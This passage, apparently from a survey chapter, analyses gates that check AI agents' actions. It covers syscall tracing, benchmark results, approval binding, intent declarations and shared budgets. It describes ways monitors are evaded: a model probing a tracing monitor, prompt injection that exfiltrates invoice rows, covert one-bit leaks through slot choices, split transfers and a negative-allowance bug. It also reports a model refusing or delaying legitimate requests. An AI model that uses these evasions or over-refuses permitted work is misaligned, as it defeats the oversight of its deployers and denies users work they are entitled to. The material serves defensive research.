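The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, character for character. A gate that decides from the text alone has to treat them alike, and so either blocks a harmless upload or lets the inventory out. Sistla and colleagues show that a rule in Cedar, the policy language that AWS chose for its gateway, has this problem, because Cedar evaluates each request by itself. Tether keeps a label on every file and updates the report's label at step 2. (How labels follow data through longer chains of actions is a matter for the next section.)

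Tether finds out what a command does by running it on a disposable layer over the real file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes it makes, including deletions, stay in the layer. As the command runs, Tether records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open, read or write to a file or to contact another machine. However convoluted its code is, a program normally has to make these calls to have any effect. Tether blocks access to the few mechanisms that bypass the calls it traces.

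Tether uses the calls to infer a sequence of actions from a list of eleven, such as read, copy, delete and upload. The command in step 1 opens the report, reads it, connects to the website and sends data, which Tether records as an upload of the report to that site. The command in step 2 opens and reads the inventory and then writes to the report, which Tether records as a copy. The gate applies its policy to these inferred actions. If it allows them all, Tether makes the file changes real. Otherwise, Tether discards the layer. Tether doesn't run the command a second time, which avoids the risk that it might behave differently.

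Network requests can't wait until the command ends, because a program often needs the reply to continue. A local proxy therefore holds each request while the gate checks the run so far, then forwards or drops it. A forwarded request can't be recalled, even if the command later does something forbidden and loses its file changes. Ligatti and colleagues found the same limit in monitors that hold actions back.

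System calls show that a program read one file and later wrote to another, but not whether anything from the first file ended up in the second. No algorithm can determine this exactly for every program, and Tether assumes that the second file does contain something from the first.

### The semantic contract

Sistla and colleagues call the mapping from system calls to actions Tether's "semantic contract", and all of Tether's guarantees depend on it. Their machine-checked proofs about the policy engine start from the inferred actions, so they don't cover this mapping. If Tether missed the copy in step 2, the report would keep its public label, and the gate would apply a correct policy to a wrong record of what happened. In a sense, then, the gate still decides from a description, but tracing software now writes that description instead of the model, which is a large improvement.

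Linux has many ways to copy a file, so the mapping is easy to get wrong. Sistla and colleagues tested it with randomly generated sequences of file operations whose correct outcome they knew. They also had a model try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether, as they repaired gaps such as overlooked hard links (second names for the same file). This evidence comes from testing, so Anderson's caution about hired attackers applies to it. Tether also relies on the operating system's kernel, which on Linux is many times larger than the system Anderson thought nobody could verify.

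### How well Tether did

For the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering on services with several parts. In the benign runs the agent only did its task, and in the harmful runs it also had a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, the model judge in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, first with Auto Mode's default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

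| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
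| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether is far ahead on the first benchmark. On the second, the judge with the policy missed two harmful runs but blocked only a third as many benign ones as Tether did, which some firms might well prefer. The judge never detected harm in scripts whose behaviour the command line didn't reveal, as one would expect of anything that reads only the payload. It could also give different verdicts on the same run.

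Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, and 7 from contact with undeclared websites. Arguably, a gate should stop those actions. The other 17 came from over-approximation. In a typical case, the agent searched a whole folder for a word, which opened every file, including secret ones, and Tether treated the agent as having read them all. When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If one run in a thousand were harmful, Tether's overall rate of 4.7% would produce about 47 false alarms for every harmful run.

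The 100% should be discounted somewhat, mainly because the table covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues also tested the policy on the same benchmarks they used to develop it, where they had tried drafts and revised them with a language model's help. However, they set each task's permissions without using any information about the harmful side tasks.

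According to the paper, 36.3% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena fall outside that group because they involve background processes or databases, which Tether can detect but doesn't model internally. A stricter policy can block these, but the paper doesn't give its false-alarm rate, and a coding agent that can't use databases would be of limited use.

A further 28.2% and 22.1% involve purely semantic harm, meaning harm that lies in the content of a permitted action. Suppose the furniture maker's agent is allowed to edit the price list and enters a wrong price. It makes the same system calls on the same file as it would for the right price. Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal monitor can handle such cases. That seems slightly too strong, because a gate could check that no price falls by more than half. But somebody would have to think of that rule first, and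 it would still allow a price that is wrong by 10%.

### Facts outside the request

A payload may describe an action's effect perfectly and still omit the fact that determines whether the action should be allowed. Suppose Harlow Timber emails to say it has changed banks, and the agent proposes to pay invoice 2217 into the new account. The payload is the same whether or not anyone at the firm has phoned Harlow to confirm the change, but the payment is proper if someone has and quite possibly fraudulent if no one has.

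*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests agents in this situation with 100 tasks, each set in a pair of simulated companies. In all but two of the pairs, the user's request, the tools and everything else the agent starts with are identical, and only a record in the company's systems differs, such as whether a payee has passed verification. The agent passes a pair if it completes the work in the company where the request is authorised and does no harm in the other.

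In this design, a fixed rule that judges by the request alone gives the same answer to identical requests, so it is wrong for one company in every identical pair and never passes a pair. Tossing a coin for each request would pass a quarter of the pairs. Zhao and Lin make this point about text classifiers, but it also applies to a gate that reads only the payload.

The benchmark tests whether models look up the missing fact when there is no gate. GPT 6.2 Astra scored highest of the 11 model configurations, passing 59.8% of the pairs, but was statistically tied with Gemini 4 Neon at 59.3%. The two failed in opposite ways. Neon never made a forbidden payment or disclosure, but in 34.3% of the unauthorised cases it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. Astra seldom did that, but it refused or delayed 31.8% of the legitimate requests.

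Across all 11 configurations, 78.3% of the violations were premature reads like Neon's. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that already had the evidence it needed. A gate therefore needs to treat reading as an effect too. An agent might open Harlow's confidential bank record, find that verification has failed, and correctly refuse to pay. A gate placed only on the payment tool would record no violation, even though the agent had already read a record it was not entitled to see.

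The 78.3% depends on the choice of tasks. In 42 of the 100 tasks, reading something too early counts as a violation, and Zhao and Lin selected tasks partly by how models did on them. They therefore wrote a separate set and froze it before running any of the tested models. On the 12 tasks in that set that restrict reading, four models passed between 30.6% and 86.1% of the pairs. When Zhao and Lin added a short checklist that named the governing policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether those conditions held, success rose to between 97.2% and 100%.

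The models could evidently apply the rule, but they did not routinely check which rule applied. That is encouraging for control planes, because a policy is a good place to keep a checklist. The gate can look up the verification record itself before it releases the bank details, so the check no longer depends on the model. But somebody has to know in advance which record governs which request, and the record has to be true. DeputyBench assumes that its records are trustworthy, whereas at a small firm the only evidence of the phone call to Harlow may be somebody's memory.

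### Between the check and the effect

After the gate allows the Harlow payment, the adapter looks up Harlow's account number and sends the money. If somebody changes the number on file between the approval and the lookup, the money goes to a different account, even though the gate and the adapter both worked as designed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Operating systems have long had a version of it, where a program checks a file by name and then opens whatever file the name refers to a moment later. The usual solution is to identify the object itself early and stop relying on its name. Here, that would mean putting the account number into the payload that the gate approves.

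Agents make the problem worse because models are slow. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. Such an agent looks at a page, takes some seconds to decide what to do, and then clicks. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement can load in the meantime and cover the place where the agent meant to click. If $s_c$ is the state of the page at the check and $s_u$ its state at the time of use, an action $a$ goes wrong when

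$$s_c \neq s_u \;\land\; \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u),$$

where $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is whatever the action refers to in state $s$. The page needn't look any different. A price can rise above the user's limit while the "buy" button stays exactly where it was.

Jiang and colleagues found the flaw widespread across the ten agents. Their fix monitors the page while the model chooses an action, checks for relevant changes just before the click, and aborts if there are any. This cuts the delay from seconds to roughly a hundred milliseconds. It can't remove the delay entirely, because a browser has no way to freeze a page while an outside program chooses an action.

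*Mind the Gap* (2025), the first study of this flaw in language-model agents generally, proposed merging the check and the action into one tool so that the model cannot pause between them. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this and two other remedies together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%. The service that carries out the action is probably the best place to close the gap. A bank, for example, can check the account number and move the money in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

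### One approval, one effect

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) builds on services that can do this. In its example, a user approves one reimbursement email with a fixed sender, recipient and attachment. Fatmi's gate already ties a permit to a fingerprint of the request, so nobody can use the permit for a different email. AID-Guard checks the exact request again at the moment of sending. If permission depends on something that can change, AID-Guard also requires the service to act only if that thing is still in the state the user approved.

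It then deals with what happens after sending. Suppose the manager approves the £3,400 payment to Harlow, the control plane sends it, and the connection drops before the bank replies. The bank may or may not have paid. If the agent tries again, Harlow may get the money twice, and the same could happen if the manager approves a replacement while the original is merely late. AID-Guard treats the approval as spent for as long as the outcome is unknown. It releases the approval, or transfers it to a single replacement, only on proof that the original had no effect and after a block that stops it from arriving late. If $\mathcal{E}(r)$ is the set of effects that result from one approved use $r$, including any replacement, the guarantee is

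$$|\mathcal{E}(r)| \leq 1.$$

The bank must be able to recognise a repeated request, report a final outcome, and permanently cancel a pending payment. If a service can't do these things, AID-Guard leaves the action marked as uncertain and permits no automatic retry. The guarantee also covers only the routes to the bank that the deployer has listed, so it fails if the deployer overlooks one, as it would with any gate.

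Tong and colleagues tested the protocol against an attacker who fully controlled the agent's proposals. AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and admitted all 44 matching legitimate proposals. In 210 trials with the payment company Stripe's test system, every outcome matched their prediction.

However, tying approvals to exact actions lowered agents' success on benign tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. A likely reason is that people often can't say in advance exactly which actions a task will need, as with the to-do list that Alice emails. In a separate experiment, agents completed nine or ten more benign tasks under a looser variant, Typed-3x, than under the strict one, and Tong and colleagues saw no unsafe effects in the 864 runs of Typed-3x.

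An approval can match an action exactly and still be a mistake. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at a security company, specify a similar scheme in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. Under it, an approval lapses if the evidence expires, the policy or the relevant state changes, or someone alters the action. They acknowledge that the scheme doesn't establish that the evidence is true, that the request matches what the person wanted, or that the outcome will be right. If the manager approves a payment on a forged invoice, the scheme will still allow that exact payment to go through once.

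### What the agent declares about itself

The model wrote the line "March timber delivery, due Friday" in the Harlow payload, and the gate has no way to check it. It would help if gates could use such lines, because an action's purpose often determines whether it is proper.

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a standard for how agents declare their intent. It is a work-in-progress draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Before each action, the agent declares its goal, its reasoning, and its confidence from 0 to 1 that the action is appropriate. The control plane stores the declaration in a log that the agent cannot alter, and the policy may take it into account. One sample rule lets an agent close a booking if its declared confidence is at least 0.8. Another permits a payment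 if the agent declares that it is following an instruction.

Both rules leave the decision to the model. An agent that wants to close the booking only has to write 0.8 as its confidence. Under the heading "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof", Sato acknowledges that nobody verifies this figure and that a compromised agent may misstate its reasons. The draft includes an automatic check that the agent did what it declared, but the check only compares the name of the declared action with the name of the action that ran. An agent that declares a payment, gives a false reason for it and then makes the payment passes the check.

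Honest agents are a problem too, because they tend to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of completing a task, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate on all five benchmarks, with each of the three methods used to elicit it. Newer models may be better calibrated, and confidence that an action is appropriate is not quite the same as confidence of success. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that an agent reporting 0.8 confidence in its actions is right 80% of the time.

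Other parts of Sato's draft are safer because they use the declaration only to make the gate stricter. If the agent declares that a person must review an action, the control plane has to hold the action even when the policy would permit it. An agent can use that field to ask for help but gains nothing by lying in it. The draft also lets a policy use the number of times the gate has refused the same action, which the control plane must take from its own log and never from the agent.

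Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, keep the model out of the matter altogether. In their system, "intent" is a number set by whoever or whatever starts the task. A routine scheduled job runs at level 0, which permits only observation, a human operator at level 1, and an explicit override at level 2. The author of each tool declares its impact on the same scale, with 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. Let $t$ be the tool, $p$ its parameters and $u$ the user. The gate allows a call only if

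$$t \in S, \qquad I(t,p) \leq \min(\sigma, c_s), \qquad C(t,p,u) = \text{allow}.$$

Here $S$ is the list of permitted tools, $I$ the declared impact, $\sigma$ the intent level, and $c_s$ an optional cap on the particular tool. $C$ is the answer from an outside service that has information about the specific resource, so the gate can look up facts that the request leaves out. A request to delete a file during a task at level 1 therefore fails, whatever reason the model gives. Guerin and Guerin observe that letting the model set its own intent would in effect let it approve its own actions. Their argument for security relies on this design, because their 40-query comparison with an ordinary agent measures speed and completion, not resistance to attack.

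A level is much less specific than a purpose. Level 1 allows the agent to write, and paying Harlow and paying Mercer Holdings are both writes, so only the outside service can distinguish them. The accuracy of the impact figure also depends on the tool's author. The figure is easy to declare for a payment tool, but for a command line the author has to work out from the text of each command whether it will read, write or delete, and by Rice's theorem no program can do that for all commands.

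## How can permitted actions add up to a forbidden result?

Even if the gate has exact information about what each action will do, it can still allow a result that the policy was meant to prevent. The furniture maker's daily cap dealt with a small case of this, in which payments to Harlow Timber that were each within the limit would have added up to too much. A cumulative violation is a breach that becomes visible only when an action is considered together with earlier ones. Preventing one takes a stateful gate, which keeps a record of earlier actions and uses it in later decisions.

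The information the gate must store depends on the rule. Some rules need only a running total, while others need a record of where each file came from, or a count shared by many agents. For at least one kind of rule, even a complete record of the run is not enough.

### Running totals

A restaurant lets an agent pay its 30 part-time staff. The agent may transfer at most $500 at a time, and at most $2,000 a day to any one person. A gate can enforce both limits exactly and still allow four transfers of $500 to each of the 30 people, for a total of $60,000 a day. The permitted total grows with the number of recipients, so if the agent can also add recipients, these limits don't cap the total.

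A daily cap of $5,000 limits how much a compromised agent can lose the restaurant in a day, but it is too low for payday, when the restaurant owes 30 people $200 each, or $6,000. The gate allows 25 payments and blocks the last five people's wages. Raising the cap to $6,000 fixes payday but lets a thief take up to $1,000 more on all the other days of the month.

The restaurant can do better with a separate allowance for payroll. The allowance opens on payday and covers one payment to each person, for the amount listed in a payroll file that the agent can't edit. A compromised agent could then use the payroll money only to pay the staff. This works because the restaurant knows in advance what legitimate payroll spending looks like. It can't know that for an emergency boiler repair, so the manager would have to approve the repair by hand. Lowering the general cap reduces the worst possible loss,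 but the manager has to approve payments more often.

A gate can keep a running total of disclosures as well as of money. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a calendar task in which each disclosure was within what the user had agreed to share, but the disclosures together could exceed it. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-30B, ran 60 times under each of three conditions. It shared too much in 22 runs with no guard and in 20 runs with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, results that are statistically indistinguishable. It never shared too much with a guard that kept a running total and refused anything beyond the agreed limit. That guard blocked nothing in 120 control runs.

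The last result is expected, because that guard was built to enforce that bound. The 20 is more informative, because checking each action against its purpose is a common way to protect agents, and here it barely helped. A second model, Gemma-4, never shared too much under any condition, so whether an agent's permitted actions add up to a forbidden result depends on the model.

### Where a file came from

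Adding up amounts doesn't help when the amounts are harmless and the problem is what a file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to the firm's outside auditor. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The policy permits the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The same request would be what the user wanted if the file held only totals.

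The smallest memory that might help is a list of the types of action the agent has taken so far. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga describes a gate that keeps such a list and forbids certain combinations within a session, such as reading confidential data and sending something outside the company. He proves that the gate prevents every forbidden outcome if each one requires a pair of action types that the policy forbids, and if the gate decides on one action at a time. The gate then refuses the second action of the pair, in whichever order they come, because the first is already on its list.

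The first assumption is hard to meet. With a complete set of forbidden pairs, none of the 544 data-stealing attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair. An attacker can also avoid a forbidden pair by adding steps, for example by writing the data to a new file and then sending that file internally. Muruaga's gate catches this sequence with a rule about ordered sequences of three actions, but someone has to think of the sequence first. Because the list starts afresh with each session, an agent can also read data in one session and send it in the next.

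The auditor's task exposes a more basic weakness, because the user has asked the agent both to read the invoices and to email an outsider. *Bounded Agents* lets the declared task lift the ban on a pair, and it would have to here, but then the ban no longer protects the raw rows. Telling the two versions of `report.csv` apart requires knowing their lineage, the chain of data and operations that produced them.

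Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks lineage, as part of a system they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A trusted recorder logs what each tool call actually did and ignores the agent's own account. When the agent writes a file $z'$ after reading the inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the monitor gives the new file all of their ancestry:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i),$$

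where $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the set of sources from which $z$ descends. Like Tether, the monitor assumes that something from every input ended up in the file, so sensitive ancestry never silently disappears. Before each consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete. In the tests, the gate blocked both violations and unknowns.

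The legitimate report also descends from the raw rows, because nobody can add up the invoices without reading them, so a rule based on ancestry alone would block it along with the wrong file. Hossain and colleagues' policies can also specify which transformations are acceptable, so that a file made by adding up rows may go to the auditor but a file made by copying them may not. This works well if the agent has a trusted tool for adding up rows. If the model writes its own script to produce the totals, the gate must again determine what a program did, which it can't always do.

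In the main test, two agents built on small open models each made 120 runs with injected text meant to cause a violation. Without the gate, they caused forbidden effects in 52 runs (43.3%) and 58 runs (48.3%). With it, they did so in 6 and 7. One agent still completed harmless tasks in 100 of 120 runs, down from 104, and the other in 106, down from 110. The monitor added a median of 24 milliseconds per check and did not call a language model.

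A separate test of 120 violating requests gave a detection rate of 89.2%. The monitor recognised 107 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six, which the gate would also have blocked. It caught 95% of violations that were evident from the request itself, but 86.2% of cumulative ones. Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor, or made its job harder, and measured one of the agents again:

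| Condition | Cumulative violations caught (of 80) | False alerts (of 120) | Forbidden effects carried out (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| No lineage | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| No memory of earlier events | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's policy | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Gaps in the event record | 51 | 8 | 8 |

A gate without memory caught only a fifth of the cumulative violations. In the last row, where the record had gaps, the gate blocked whatever it couldn't assess. As a result, only eight forbidden effects got through, but completion of harmless tasks fell to 76.7%.

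These results are good evidence that lineage helps, but not that a rate of 5% would hold elsewhere. All the runs come from 24 pairs of scenarios, repeated with different random seeds, and the adapted attacks followed a fixed strategy. The monitor also assumes a complete and honest record of what every tool did, which few companies have. (The paper also includes a study of how well people judge such requests, which a later section takes up.)

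### Rules that no single run can break

Pandey and colleagues' main result concerns a rule that a gate can't enforce even with more memory. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy. The times it offers may depend on whether a slot is busy, but not on why. In one version of the user's calendar, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another version, the same busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both versions, so either offer is permitted on its own. But if the interview changed the offer, anyone who knows how the assistant chooses times can learn about the interview from the offer of slot 11.

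The rule against this is a relational property, so checking it means comparing runs. For a run $t$, let $\mathrm{low}(t)$ be the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, $\mathrm{hi}(t)$ the private context, and $\mathrm{obs}(t)$ what the assistant discloses. Let $D$ pick out the part of the context that the purpose entitles the assistant to use (here, which slots are free), and let $\alpha$ pick out the part of the disclosure that the policy cares about. A set of runs obeys the rule if, for every two runs $t$ and $t'$ in it,

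$$\mathrm{low}(t) = \mathrm{low}(t') \;\land\; D(\mathrm{hi}(t)) = D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \;\Longrightarrow\; \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t)) = \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t')).$$

In words, if two runs agree on everything that the assistant may take into account, they must also agree on what it discloses.

Pandey and colleagues' Theorem 3 states that a monitor which looks at one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, detects no violation of this rule at all. The proof takes three steps:

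1. Take any single run and ask whether it obeys the rule by itself. The only run available for comparison is the run itself, and it discloses the same thing as itself, so it obeys.
2. An alarm about any single run is therefore a false alarm.
3. A monitor that never raises false alarms must stay silent about every run, so it detects nothing.

The argument doesn't depend on the monitor's intelligence, computing power or memory length, so a better model in the gate would not help.

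The proof may look like a trick because it is so short and rests mostly on the definition. The rule counts each run on its own as innocent, so an alarm about slot 11 is "false" even if the assistant chose that slot because of the interview. A companion theorem gives a more convincing reason. Any offer the monitor might see could come from an assistant that made it because of an innocent tie-break or from one that made it because of the interview. The monitor sees the same thing in both cases, so it must be wrong about one of them. Language models also behave partly at random, so two runs can differ by chance, and even comparing many runs gives only statistical evidence.

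According to Pandey and colleagues, this leaves three ways to detect such violations. The deployer can accept false alarms, for instance by blocking every message once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar. The deployer can also audit the assistant offline by running it repeatedly on calendars that differ only in those reasons, or compare runs while the assistant is in use.

They also mention prevention, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the component that writes the offers can read only a calendar marked "free" and "busy", the offers can't depend on the interview. This seems clearly the best solution for scheduling, and it applies the old principle of least privilege to information. But an assistant that can't see why a slot is busy can't suggest moving a trivial meeting to make room for an important one.

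Pandey and colleagues had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, act as monitors and judge the leaking runs one step at a time, across ten scenarios repeated three times each. Eight models blocked nothing in any of the 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in three, but also in one of 30 harmless control trials. All nine blocked an openly forbidden email every time, so leniency alone doesn't explain the missed leaks. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

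Given the theorem, checking step by step was bound to miss the leaks. The second result is more useful, because it suggests that today's models can recognise the pattern when shown the right pair of runs. But Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models would flag an innocent pair, and a model that flagged every pair would also score 30 out of 30.

Pandey and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, leaks in this way. They ran 80 scheduling episodes that differed only in the hidden reason and found no leak, so with 95% confidence the model's leak rate on that task is at most 3.7%. The assistant offered identical slots in both conditions. An initial analysis reported a strong signal only because its program counted a word whose phrasing happened to differ between them. The same model also refused all ten injected requests to forward a document and stayed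 within a narrow permission to share in all ten trials of another task.

The evidence for this failure is still mostly mathematical. The tasks are synthetic, and the formal models that Pandey and colleagues analyse are small enough for a computer to check exhaustively. These limitations don't affect the theorem, but they mean that nobody knows how often the problem arises in ordinary work. The 80 episodes also provide little evidence about a model that deliberately leaks information. Each choice between two equally acceptable slots can carry one bit to somebody who knows the code, and a gate that permits both slots would not block it.

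### Several agents and one limit

The examples so far involve one agent, but firms increasingly run many. Limiting each agent doesn't limit the group's total, just as limiting payments to each recipient didn't limit the restaurant's total payments. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two agents share an unspent budget of 10. Each checks that it may spend 6 and then does, so together they spend 12. Both checks were correct given what each agent could see, but neither agent could see the combined spending.

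*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates the same problem on a larger scale. Fifty purchasing agents each manage one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. Their owner accepts at most $250,000 per trading day in possible losses that cancelling orders couldn't recover. The agents normally buy at different times and stay well within this limit, but a supplier's price alert gives them all a reason to buy at once. The gates on the individual agents approved every order, and the group exceeded the limit in all 300 simulated runs, with possible losses averaging 2.4 times the limit. A group of ten agents stayed within the limit, but a thousand agents reached 48 times the limit, or $12 million.

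The simulation assumes that agents tend to act together, and some evidence supports this. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, Mohammadi found that when agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them carried out the same outward action. People can be tricked too, but a large group of them would probably not all fall for the same trick at the same time.

Something therefore has to keep the shared count, and Heng's experiments suggest that it shouldn't be the agents. A team of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) was allowed at most 20 commands in total. In five runs, ordinary teams ran 57 to 72. When Heng showed the agents the live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. When the program around the models refused the 21st command, every team stopped at exactly 20 and made about as much progress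 on the task as before. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the difference between informing the agents and enforcing the limit is large enough to take seriously.

Fixed quotas also worked in Heng's test. The executor got 14 commands and the verifier 6, and no team went over the limit. Each gate can enforce its own quota without consulting the others, but one agent can't use what another leaves over. An earlier round of the experiment failed because the guard counted entries in an internal ledger but didn't count the shell commands that the teams were using to break the limit.

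Agents also create other agents, by delegating parts of a task to helpers. A helper must not gain powers that the delegating agent lacks. In *Bounded Agents*, a set of permissions lists the permitted resources $R$, the permitted action types, the permitted classes of data, and the forbidden combinations $X$. A helper may use only the resources that both the delegating agent and the helper's own role permit, and it must respect the forbidden combinations of both:

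$$R_{\text{helper}} = R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{helper}} = X_{\text{agent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}.$$

Action types and classes of data follow the same rule as resources.

When an agent delegates to a helper, the three sets of permissions can only stay the same or shrink, and the set of forbidden combinations can only stay the same or grow. The helper also inherits the record of what the agents above it have already spent. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach therefore never increase from one link of the delegation chain to the next. If an attacker takes over a helper, the damage is limited to what that helper could do.

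This theorem covers only a single chain of delegation, though, not an agent with two helpers. If the agent has £1,000 left to spend, each helper may inherit that full amount, and together they could spend £2,000 unless one counter tracks what both spend.

*Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, avoids this by splitting the budget. When a parent agent gives a helper an allowance, the money leaves the parent's account, so they can't both spend it. The design was sound, but version 0.0.3 failed to reject negative amounts. This let a parent with £1,000 give a helper an allowance of minus £500 and end up with £1,500.

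*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a different system, which counts each use of a resource against the acting agent and every agent above it in the chain. It reserves the maximum possible amount before the action starts and records the actual use afterwards. If it can't establish what happened, it counts the maximum. The reservation comes first because an email that has already gone out can't be undone if the accounting fails.

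Mohammadi's solution for the purchasing agents is a shared ledger. Roughly, a trusted program estimates how much the firm could lose on each order before it is placed, reserves that amount in one account for the whole group, and refuses the order if the account would exceed its limit. None of the 300 runs with the ledger exceeded the limit. The ledger also stopped an attacker from evading the caps by splitting a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces. The individual gates let all of it through, whereas the ledger let through $459,000, however small the pieces were. A circuit breaker that halted everything once losses reached the limit did worse, because by then the orders could not be reversed. When there was a delay in observing the losses, they ended at 2.2 times the limit.

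As in the restaurant example, this protection also blocks legitimate work. The ledger admitted only 14% of the purchases that the agents proposed during the rush, and once the budget was gone, ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. An attacker could exhaust the budget on purpose to stop the firm from buying anything. Giving each workflow its own budget helps. In one test, separate budgets raised the share of a well-behaved workflow's orders that went through from 48% to 89% while another workflow was misbehaving.

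The more fundamental difficulty is charging the right amounts to the ledger. When Mohammadi halved the charges, the group exceeded its real limit in 32% of runs. When a single event made many orders harder to cancel at the same time, the group exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the ledger showed no breach. Adding up the charges assumed that the losses were independent, but the event affected many orders at once.

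### Privacy budgets

For at least one kind of harm, a good rule for adding up does exist. When a statistics office publishes figures based on confidential records, each figure can reveal a little about the people in them. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. Take any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $G$ of possible outputs. A procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

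$$\Pr[A(x) \in G] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(x') \in G].$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, no result becomes more than about 11% likelier because of any one person's data.

This is a relational property, since it compares what the procedure does with two different datasets, so nobody could check it by looking at one published table. The office can still guarantee it because the office writes the program that adds the noise and can prove what the program does before running it.

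Suppose the office publishes several figures, with privacy losses $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \ldots, \varepsilon_k$. One person's data can change the probability of the first result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_1}$. Given that result, it can change the probability of the second by at most $e^{\varepsilon_2}$, and so on. The probability of the whole series is the product of these probabilities, so it changes by at most

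$$e^{\varepsilon_1} \times e^{\varepsilon_2} \times \cdots \times e^{\varepsilon_k} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \cdots + \varepsilon_k}.$$

The privacy losses add up, so a gate can keep a running total and refuse any query that would take it over the budget. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) calls such a gate a privacy filter and proves that this simple total remains valid even when the analyst chooses each question, and how much privacy loss to allow for it, after seeing the earlier answers. This kind of guarantee is desirable for an agent because it holds whatever the analyst asks next.

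The simple total is an upper bound on the privacy loss, and often a loose one. A hundred queries at 0.1 each add up to 10. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) proves a sharper rule for such freely chosen queries. Under that rule the loss is about 5.8, if the office accepts roughly one chance in a million of a greater loss. Rogers and colleagues had shown that an earlier version of the rule can fail if analysts apply it to privacy losses they chose along the way.

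Someone still has to track the total. For the 2020 US census, one committee managed the privacy budget for all the published data, according to the Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.13* (2019). Many publications would draw on that budget (*Memorandum 2019.25*, 2019). If each publication had had its own committee and budget, the census would have had the same problem as the purchasing agents.

The committee also had to choose the size of the budget, which the mathematics doesn't determine. For the data used to redraw electoral districts, it chose 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing, as the bureau announced in *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*. In the worst case, that allows one person's data to make a result about 330 million times likelier. The real risk to any individual was presumably far smaller, but tracking the budget exactly doesn't ensure that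 its limit is safe.

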